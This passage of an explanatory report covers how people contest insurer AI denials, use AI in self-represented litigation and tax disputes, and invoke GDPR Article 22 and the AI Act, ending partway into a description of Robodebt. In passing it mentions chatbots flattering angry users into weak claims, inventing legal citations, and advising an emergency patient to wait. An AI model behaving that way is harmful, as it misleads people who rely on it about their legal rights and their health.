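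The court has not decided whether the company broke its promise, or whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31 to request such a class action and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back, because at a hearing on September 1 the judge extended another deadline and asked both sides to propose further changes, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). She also let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price regulators have approved.

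Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict. That case and the one against Cigna were still open in late September 2026. Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple tool for matching billing codes, not AI, and that it checks claims only after patients have been treated. A patient who needs care now cannot wait for these cases to end and would do better to appeal before the deadline.

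## Using AI to argue against a court opponent or a tax authority

Far more people now sue in American federal courts without a lawyer than before ChatGPT, and AI is probably part of the reason. AI makes a complaint much easier to write, but no study seems to have shown that it helps people win. In tax disputes, the taxpayer's records often matter more than the quality of the writing.

### What a case takes besides writing

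A self-represented litigant conducts a court case without a lawyer. Americans also use the term "pro se", and the British say "litigant in person". Unlike a patient appealing to an insurer, a litigant usually faces an opponent who is trying to get the case dismissed.

The litigant first has to state a valid claim. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) explains that in a US federal court, the complaint that opens the case must show that the court has the power to hear it, usually because the claim rests on federal law or because people from different states are disputing more than $75,000. The complaint must also allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. Most state courts only require it to tell the other side what the dispute is about. Even there, a tenant who writes three pages about a rude landlord has no claim unless they describe something the law forbids,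 such as keeping a deposit without grounds.

The litigant then has to meet a series of deadlines, and can lose a good case by missing one. A federal plaintiff generally has 90 days to get the complaint to the defendant, who generally has 21 days to respond.

The litigant also has to answer motions, which are requests for the judge to make a ruling. Defendants often start with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. Later they may ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. To defeat that motion, the litigant needs documents or sworn statements that prove the disputed facts.

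AI helps most with stating the claim and answering motions. A chatbot can list what a claim requires, organize a rambling account into numbered paragraphs and explain the arguments in a motion. It is less reliable on deadlines, which can depend on local rules and the day a document arrived, so the litigant should confirm them with the court's published rules or the clerk. It helps least with proving facts. A chatbot can sort a tenant's messages from the past year into a timeline, but it can't supply a missing text in which the landlord agreed to a dog.

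Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, and the officer was removed from frontline duty. A self-represented litigant who uses a chatbot to improve a witness's story risks the same criticism, and the opponent can question the witness about every sentence.

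Litigants are also responsible for what they sign. In New York, the rules on signing court papers apply to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). The paper found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents.

### The rise in cases without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490.

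Nearly all of the increase in self-representation came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was largest in the kinds of cases that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Self-representation barely rose in complex fields such as patents, where a good complaint is only a small part of the work.

By spring 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 entries in the court's record during their first 180 days, up from 16.9. The average for cases in which both sides had lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5. Someone who uses AI to write more motions may therefore face an opponent who is also filing more.

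Shah and Levy looked for AI use directly by running Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably has too few by self-represented litigants, so the share of self-represented litigants who use AI is probably higher than 18%.

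### Whether AI caused the rise

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attribute more to AI than their data can support. Shah and Levy say they cannot identify a causal effect, but their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven".

One of Georgetown's objections is that AI detectors are unreliable. They can wrongly flag writing by people who use English as a second language, and they can miss paraphrased AI text. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram also did not include legal writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) supports the general concern, reporting that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

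Still, the increase in AI use looks real, though the exact share is uncertain. False alarms are unlikely to explain Shah and Levy's result, because the same detector flagged almost none of the older complaints. If it missed paraphrased text, the true share would be higher than 18%. The Stanford team calibrated its detectors using filings in which courts had found invented material, and estimated that more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026 showed signs of AI. The team found a similar share in San Francisco, and AI drafting was especially common among people without lawyers, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

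Georgetown's other main objection is that Shah and Levy ignored economic hardship and politics. People who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers, but that would mostly produce more self-represented defendants, and their number fell slightly. Georgetown also points out that federal agencies cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. This fits the kinds of cases that grew, but the share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024, before those cuts.

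The timing of the rise does not perfectly match AI use either. In 2024 the detector flagged only 3.5% of complaints, so the flagged complaints could account for that year's rise only if nearly all of them came from new self-represented litigants. The detector or the sample may have missed many AI-written complaints, some people may have used AI only for advice, or something else may have contributed. AI is probably one important cause, but nobody has measured how much of the increase it explains.

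### Whether AI helps people win

Georgetown uses Shah and Levy's own figures to argue that outcomes for self-represented litigants may be improving. The figures cover cases that ended within 180 days, which avoids comparing old cases that have had years to finish with new ones that have not.

| Outcome of self-represented cases | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
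| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Losses fell by six percentage points, as Georgetown says, but dismissals rose by three. Their combined share fell from 79% to 76%, and settlements made up the difference. This is a small improvement at most, and the figures don't show whether the settlements were any good.

The number of settlements grew from about 390 to more than 900 per quarter, a much larger increase than in their share. If AI brought in many of the additional litigants, it may have helped hundreds of people per quarter get something from an opponent, even if it did not improve anyone's odds.

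Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared self-represented plaintiffs' complaints that showed signs of AI with others from the same period. The signs were three features of the text, including unusually even sentence lengths and words that AI models overuse. The study covered complaints written without a court form, in civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other federal statutes.

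Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the 406 complaints with signs of AI and 53.6% of the 1,911 others. The difference amounts to about 30 extra dismissals and is unlikely to be due to chance. Among cases that reached a clear judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 6.4% of those with AI-flagged complaints and 8.4% of the others. But the 6.4% represents only three wins in 47 cases, and a fourth would have made the rates about equal, so the win rates do not show that AI helps or hurts.

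The comparison holds the period, the type of document and the two broad categories of case constant, but the outcome figures do not adjust for anything else. The AI-flagged complaints may have made stronger or weaker claims than the others. The share of complaints flagged also ranged from about 15% in some federal circuits to 33% in another, so differences between judges could explain part of the gap in outcomes. Cohen-Sasson also found that 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from apparent first-time plaintiffs, compared with 70.2% of the others, and inexperience may hurt a case whether or not the plaintiff uses AI.

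Some of the dismissal gap could also come from the age of the cases rather than from AI. Signs of AI became more common over time, so the flagged complaints were probably newer on average. A recent case can appear among the finished ones only if it ended quickly, and quick endings are often dismissals. Shah and Levy give each case the same time to finish and find a much smaller change in dismissals. But they compare all self-represented cases before and after AI, so their figures could hide a larger effect among the minority of litigants who used it.

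Cohen-Sasson offers plausible reasons why AI complaints might do worse. The AI complaints contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but federal judges deciding whether to dismiss a case look for specific facts that support the claim. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with an angry user may make a poor claim seem strong. The study could not separate these explanations.

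Cohen-Sasson also argues that getting into court has value apart from winning, because people want a hearing and a chance to take part. This is a fair reason not to judge AI by win rates alone. But a litigant can be heard without having a realistic chance of changing the outcome. Filing a federal case also costs $405 unless the court waives the fee, and a litigant who loses on the merits generally cannot bring the same claim again.

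### Invented cases and sanctions

The best-known risk of AI in court is the hallucinated citation. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

New cases seem to be slowing down. In April, Charlotin said the rate was still increasing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By November, however, the count had fallen from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. The fall may turn out smaller, because older cases are also added to the database. It grew by 150 cases between mid-October and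 November 23, more than the count for the fourth quarter so far.

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the American entries in Charlotin's database. Figures from separate collections appear in Law360 Canada and in the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

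| Country | Decisions or entries | Share involving self-represented litigants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States (Vaquill) | 1,492 | 59% |
| Canada (Law360 Canada) | 111 | 78% |
| United Kingdom (Lee) | 100 | 64% |

These shares do not show that self-represented litigants make more mistakes with AI than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many filings by either group used AI or how many invented cases judges and opponents missed. The British collection also includes suspected and disputed errors. In the American data, entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

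Courts often only warn self-represented litigants. Charlotin's database includes 35 entries for them dated from March 31 to April 8, 2026. The court warned or admonished the litigant in 16 entries, and nine list no sanction. Courts struck out or disregarded filings in three cases, demanded an explanation in two and moved toward making the litigant pay costs in another. In the remaining four, courts dismissed a case or claim, at least two of them because of fabricated citations or misuse of AI. The sample covers only nine days, but it shows that losing the whole case is a real risk.

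Lawyers can face large bills. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers gave a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers in that case had removed the invented cases from a filing but kept the legal claims that relied on them, and the court called this a cover-up. Other judges have said that prompt honesty would have led to a lighter penalty. A litigant who finds a fake citation in their own filing should therefore tell the court and the other side, and withdraw the point unless a real source supports it.

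A weak claim can fail even if all its citations are real. In *Staley v. City of Elba*, a court in Alabama noticed that a self-represented plaintiff had cited cases that do not exist, but imposed no sanction. It dismissed the case because the plaintiff had not stated a valid claim.

Litigants should check their opponent's citations too, and an AI citation checker can help. Bot Mutiny, summarizing a report in the Guardian, describes a $21 million London dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. Exposing an invented ruling weakens the opponent's argument, but the litigant still has to prove their own.

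### Disputing a tax bill

American tax disputes usually start when the IRS audits a return and proposes a change. The taxpayer generally has 30 days to ask for a review by the agency's appeals office, which can offer a compromise if the IRS might lose in court. If they don't agree, the IRS sends a notice of deficiency, and the taxpayer generally has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, where they can contest the bill before paying it. Someone who misses that deadline usually has to pay first, then ask for a refund and sue if the IRS refuses. For disputes of up to $50,000 a year, taxpayers can choose a simpler Tax Court procedure, but they give up the right to appeal.

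A chatbot can explain an IRS notice, point out the deadline and help draft a petition. But in most cases, the taxpayer has to prove that the IRS is wrong. Suppose a self-employed decorator deducted $8,000 for driving to jobs, and the IRS rejected the deduction because the decorator had no mileage log. A chatbot could explain very well why business driving is deductible, but the IRS does not dispute that. The decorator needs records of the trips. A chatbot would help most by suggesting where to find them, such as in old invoices, calendars and repair bills that show the car's mileage.

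A chatbot is more likely to be wrong if the dispute is about the law, as the Vals AI test of corporate tax research suggested. Professionals can make the same kind of error. In *Clinco v. Commissioner* (2026), a lawyer cited nonexistent cases. Paying a lawyer does not guarantee that somebody has checked the citations, so a client can reasonably ask who checked them.

The tax authority's filings deserve the same scrutiny. In the Khoja matter, a judge questioned the apparent use of AI in the authority's motion. A taxpayer who receives a motion full of official-looking citations may assume they are right and give up, but the main ones are worth looking up. If one is fake, the taxpayer has a good answer to that part of the motion, though the tax may still be due.

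### Tax tribunals in Britain

British taxpayers normally have 30 days to appeal a decision by HMRC. They can ask a different HMRC officer to review it, or take the appeal to the independent First-tier Tribunal. In most tax cases there, each side pays its own costs, so appealing is less risky than going to an ordinary court.

*Harber v HMRC* (2023) was an early example of a taxpayer citing invented cases to the tribunal. Felicity Harber was appealing a penalty for failing to tell HMRC about capital gains tax on a property. She cited nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won with similar excuses, but none of them existed. The tribunal accepted that she had not known this and did not punish her for it. She lost because it found that she had no reasonable excuse for failing to report the tax.

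Such cases have since spread through the tribunals. The employment, First-tier and Upper Tribunals account for 61 of the 100 entries in Lee's collection, which also includes a Scottish tax case, *LMT Property Investors v Revenue Scotland*. Many of the people caught there had no lawyer, which isn't surprising because tribunals are meant to be usable without one.

*Zzaman v HMRC* (2025) involved a less obvious error. Bodrul Zzaman represented himself in a dispute over a tax charge on child benefit and used AI to prepare his case. The decisions he cited were real but did not support his arguments, so searching for their names would not have revealed the problem. The tribunal suggested that people in his position ask the AI about the shortcomings of their case. A taxpayer who does this before appealing has time to find missing evidence or drop a hopeless argument.

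## Using the legal right to contest an automated decision

European law lets people contest some decisions that computers make about them and have a human reconsider. But the right covers only decisions made without real human involvement, and the person affected usually can't tell whether a human was involved. The right also doesn't help someone whose chatbot gave them bad advice, because advice is not a decision about the person who asked for it.

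### How Article 22 works

The right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 bans organizations from making a decision about a person solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly serious way. The ban has exceptions, and people have the right to contest decisions made under some of them.

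An automated decision can be a refused loan, a canceled benefit or a blocked account. A simple scoring formula can produce one without AI or human involvement.

The main difficulty with Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee genuinely considers the case, Article 22 does not apply, even if the employee agrees with the software. Approving whatever the software recommends does not count as human involvement. In one Dutch case, four Uber drivers challenged the loss of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Uber had not heard the drivers, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

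That ruling helps non-experts because it left the company to prove what its reviewers did. Giving reviewers the power to decide may not be enough, because they also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the software. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* (2022) draws this lesson from cases about Portuguese exam-monitoring software, Dutch gun permits and Austrian jobseekers.

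The right also applies only if the decision is serious enough. The GDPR's examples are an automatic refusal of online credit and automated recruitment. In cases about Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, an Amsterdam court considered how sensitive the data were, whether the effects were temporary or permanent, whether they influenced the drivers' behavior and how much money was at stake. A mortgage refusal would almost certainly qualify, but a slightly higher insurance premium might not.

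An organization may still automate a serious decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorizes the decision, that law must provide its own safeguards. German law, for example, allows fully automated tax assessments, and taxpayers contest them through the ordinary objection procedure, normally within a month.

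Article 22(3) leaves the review largely undefined. It does not require an independent reviewer or specify when the reviewer must change the decision. The organization generally has a month to respond to a request, and it can take two more if the request is complicated.

### Scores that others rely on

Companies often base their decisions on a score that another company calculated. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a bank a poor score for a customer, and the bank refused the customer a loan. When the customer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

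In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. If only the bank's refusal of the loan had counted as a decision, the customer would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA knew but would not have been responsible for the decision.

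Until then, courts and regulators had generally not treated predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Now, if a credit bureau's score effectively determines a refusal, the rules on automated decisions apply to the bureau even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

The customer still has to find out how much weight the bank gave the score. If the bank also considered income, savings and an interview, the score may not have been decisive. The ruling concerned credit scores, but the same reasoning seems to apply to an insurer that buys a health risk score from another company.

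### The explanation a person can demand

A person needs to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak.

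The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complicated formula does not satisfy the duty. It may be enough to explain how a change in the personal data would have altered the result.

Suppose the customer learns that the assessment used a monthly income of €1,500 and that €1,800 would have been enough. If they actually earn €1,900, they can send a pay slip and have a strong case. If they do earn €1,500, the explanation shows what would have to change, but they have no ground for contesting the assessment unless they can show that the threshold itself is unlawful.

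A company that considers information about an automated decision a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. This protects customers from blanket refusals to disclose, but someone denied a €10 phone contract may have to start formal proceedings just to learn why.

### A refused life insurance application

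Suppose someone in an EU country needs life insurance to get a mortgage. In an online form, the insurer asks whether they have ever seen a specialist about their heart. They answer yes, because a cardiologist once checked a heart murmur and found it harmless. They also tick a box allowing the insurer to use their health data in an automated assessment. Two minutes later, the insurer emails to say it cannot offer them a policy because of their risk profile.

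| Step | What the applicant has | Where a non-expert would stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a decision? | The email refusing the policy | Unlikely to stall |
| Was it solely automated? | Only the two-minute reply as a clue | Very likely, because only the insurer knows |
| Is the effect serious? | The mortgage depends on the policy | Possibly, if the insurer points to other insurers |
| Which exception applies? | The ticked box | Likely, because health data have a stricter rule |
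| What was the reason? | The words "risk profile" | Likely, unless they know they can demand more |
| What should change? | The cardiologist's letter | Unlikely, once they know the reason |

The second step is the hardest. The applicant can send the insurer an access request asking whether it made the decision automatically, which data it used and how they affected the result. If the insurer replies that an underwriter reviewed the application, the applicant can ask what the underwriter read and whether the underwriter could have changed the outcome. The applicant has no practical way to check the insurer's answers without help from a regulator or a court.

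An insurer would normally claim that it needs automation for the contract, but to use health data it also needs either the applicant's explicit consent or a law that allows such use for reasons of substantial public interest. If the applicant could not have applied without consenting, they could argue that the consent was not freely given. Few non-experts would think of this argument, and they may not want to use it, since winning would show that the decision was unlawful but would not get them a policy.

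Once the applicant knows that the software treated the cardiologist visit as heart disease, contesting the decision is fairly easy. They can send the letter, explain the mistake and ask for a decision by someone with the authority to approve the policy. As with the landlord's £1,000 allowance, the applicant knows the decisive fact and mainly needs to learn that it matters.

The applicant does not have to prove that Article 22 applies before sending the letter. Insurers have ordinary complaint procedures, and the GDPR's right to correct inaccurate data applies whether or not a human made the decision. Using these first would usually be sensible, because a mortgage offer could expire while the insurer takes up to three months to answer a request. American patients whose health insurer refuses treatment have more detailed appeal rights.

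Even a successful request for human review guarantees only that a person will reconsider the case. Article 22 does not entitle anyone to insurance, and an insurer may lawfully refuse an applicant who really has heart disease. The reviewer may also see the software's decision before assessing the case. Even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study got far more cases wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion, so an underwriter might well repeat the software's mistake.

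### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as judging people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, and assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices.

Unlike the right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not depend on full automation. In *AI Act*, Kowalski (2026) writes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so it can be high-risk even when a human is involved.

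Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The article does not give the applicant a right to a review. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the draft version required features that make oversight possible but did not ensure that anybody would use them. The final Act separately requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

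Article 86 is more useful to the person affected. Someone subject to a serious decision based on the output of an Annex III system can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right excludes AI used in critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). Because the GDPR's explanation covers fully automated decisions, Article 86 matters most when a human made the final decision. It gives a right to an explanation but not to human review.

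Article 86 also excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor relies on AI to read a scan would therefore generally have no right under the article to an explanation of the diagnosis.

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of these rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table gives the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

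| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Article 86 (explanation of a decision) | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 14 (human oversight) for Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 14 (human oversight) for Annex I products | August 2, 2028 |
| Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since August 2026, but it may cover few decisions for now. It covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts most systems on the market before that date unless their design later changes significantly. An insurer that keeps its current software unchanged could therefore argue that it owes applicants no explanation under Article 86, even after 2027. This reading seems to follow from the amended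 text, though courts may read the exemption more narrowly.

People may not know they have the right. The duty to tell someone that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them starts only in December 2027. Those who ask and get no answer may have trouble finding out where to complain. Only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had given the Commission a contact point for the authorities that supervise AI systems when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared, after the amendments had passed.

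### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a second package of amendments, which would change the GDPR itself. At present, an organization that claims automation is necessary for a contract has a weaker case if a human could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. According to Turki, a European Trade Union Institute study found that the change would have strengthened Uber's position against the drivers who lost their accounts.

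The proposal would also give organizations more grounds to refuse access requests, for example when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. This could harm non-experts more than the change to Article 22, because the access request is how they find out whether a decision was automated. The life insurance applicant's request might be harder to refuse than the worker's, because contesting an automated decision is itself a use of data protection law. But the insurer could still dispute the applicant's motives, and the applicant would have to respond.

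The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 100 civil society organizations oppose it.

None of this is law yet. A March 2026 draft by the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). It will then negotiate with the Council, and the current Article 22 applies until the two adopt a final text.

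### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. Organizations may now generally automate serious decisions that use ordinary personal data without fitting one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the outcome.

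The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a British life insurance applicant is in much the same position as one in the EU. For other applicants, it mostly no longer matters which exception applies. The harder question is still whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, because the safeguards apply only if there was none. The change will probably lead to more automated decisions, and people will have the same difficulty finding out about them.

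United States federal law gives people no general right to contest an automated decision. Older consumer laws apply to particular kinds of decisions, whether a person or a computer made them. A lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If a lender, insurer or employer turns someone down partly because of a consumer report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. The person can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate.

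These laws are narrower than Article 22 but easier for a non-expert to use. The person gets a notice without asking for one, does not need to know whether the decision was automated, and contests a specific fact, such as a debt they have already paid. But the person generally can't make the lender reconsider how much weight it gave a correct fact. Decisions by government agencies are different because the Constitution often requires notice and a hearing before an agency takes away a benefit.

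From January 2027, California's privacy rules require businesses that use automated technology for certain important decisions to explain how it works and let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that included an appeal with human review, but lawmakers postponed it in 2025.

### Why a chatbot's advice falls outside

The right to contest an automated decision applies to decisions an organization makes about a person. When an OpenAI chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that the landlord can ban their dog, OpenAI has not decided anything about the tenancy. The tenant decides whether to give up the dog. Similarly, when ChatGPT Health advises a patient with an emergency to wait a day or two, the patient decides whether to wait. Nobody has refused them care, although the consequences may be worse than those of a refused loan.

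*SCHUFA* does not seem to change this. In that case, another company relied on the score to decide whether to contract with the customer, whereas a user who relies on a chatbot's answer makes their own decision. Article 86 of the AI Act does not help that user either, because it covers only decisions by organizations and people who use AI in a professional capacity.

These laws can apply to the same chatbot when someone else uses it. If a letting agency pastes rental applications into ChatGPT and rejects everyone it advises against, the rejected applicants may be able to invoke Article 22. A health service that let a chatbot decide who gets an urgent appointment would also be making automated decisions about patients.

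For ordinary advice, the law mainly requires transparency. Since August 2026, companies in the EU have had to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. But users can know that an AI wrote an answer without knowing whether it is wrong, as the experiments on recognizing AI writing showed. A person who has already acted on bad advice can only try to recover the loss, usually under contract, negligence or consumer law.

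### What people need, and how often they contest

People often need information before they can contest a decision. In a second Dutch case, six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for details of how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. They went to court in 2020 with support from a drivers' union and largely won on appeal in 2023. A driver without such support would have struggled to keep going for that long. Aida Ponce Del Castillo, one of the trade union study's researchers, points out in Turki's article that workers can correctly suspect their employer of illegal monitoring but lack the evidence to prove it.

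In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a review by a human, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also wanted the reviewer to understand their situation fully. The reviews were imagined, so people facing a real refusal may have different priorities. Article 22(3) covers human review and participation fairly well but does little to ensure speed.

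Few people seem to use the right. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about four in ten people in the EU had heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. The true share may be lower, since some may have been thinking of an ordinary complaint. No regular EU-wide count of Article 22 requests or their results appears to exist, so there are no figures like those on American insurance appeals. We can't tell how many automated decisions are wrong, how many people contest them or how often they succeed.

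### Individual rights or audits

The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu argues in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022) that explanations should serve the right to contest. On this view, people need to know which facts the software used, which rules it applied and why those rules justify the result, so that they can dispute each of them, and a description of how the software works is not enough. The life insurance applicant needs this information because the term "risk profile" doesn't show which fact or rule led to the decision.

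*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argues more broadly that contesting can correct errors, that it respects people's dignity and that organizations behave better when they have to answer for their decisions. It also distinguishes vague standards, such as Article 22(3), from detailed rules. Under American credit card law, for example, a customer has 60 days to dispute a billing error in writing, and the bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. A non-expert can follow such a procedure without knowing legal theory, which is a good argument for adding deadlines and a standard of review to Article 22.

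Critics reply that individual rights leave the work of contesting decisions to the people least able to do it. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation could give people a false sense of control, because most of them lack the time and expertise to use it. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies on such oversight. He concluded that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms as these policies assume, and that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch benefits scandal support the critics, since both went on for years even though people could object to their own debts.

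Auditing a random sample of decisions can reveal errors that the people affected don't contest. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 applicants a year, including 200 it refuses wrongly because its software treats every visit to a heart specialist as heart disease. If 20% of those 200 contest the decision and all of them win, the insurer corrects 40 errors and leaves 160. An auditor who checks 50 random refusals against the medical records would expect to find about ten with the same mistake, and the insurer could then correct all 200.

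Suppose instead that the insurer has mixed up two patients' records. An auditor who checks 50 of the 1,000 refusals has only a 5% chance of opening any particular file. The applicant would notice the mistake as soon as they saw the records. Audits are therefore better for finding errors that affect many people, and individual rights for finding errors that depend on one person's circumstances.

The Italian data protection authority fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for failing to verify that their automated decisions about riders were accurate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In a case about software for detecting tax fraud, Slovakia's Constitutional Court held that the law should provide additional safeguards. These include telling people about automated assessments that affect them and checking the system's error rate, which taxpayers could hardly have measured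 themselves.

Individual contests and oversight by regulators also depend on each other. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* each began with one person who wanted to know why they had been refused, and the rulings now apply to everyone in the EU. If regulators collected the results of individual contests, they could use a few successful complaints about heart specialists to decide which insurer to audit. Article 22 does not require organizations to report those results, so an insurer can correct one applicant's file without changing the software.

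## What happened when people contested automated debts

Governments in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had a right to object. Some did, and in Australia most tribunal rulings on the method were in their favor, but both programs ran for years. Neither program used a modern AI model. The Australian software mostly did division, and the Dutch software was an older statistical model that helped choose whom to check. The cases are therefore evidence about contesting automated debts on a large scale, not about how accurate AI is.

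### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a program that Australia's Department of Human Services started in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The department compared the income people had declared while receiving benefits with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over a period, often the period the employer had given. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces this description from the public inquiry that reported in 2023.

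The method fails because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year, loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's record covers the whole year, averaging gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150.

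| Per fortnight | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit received | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
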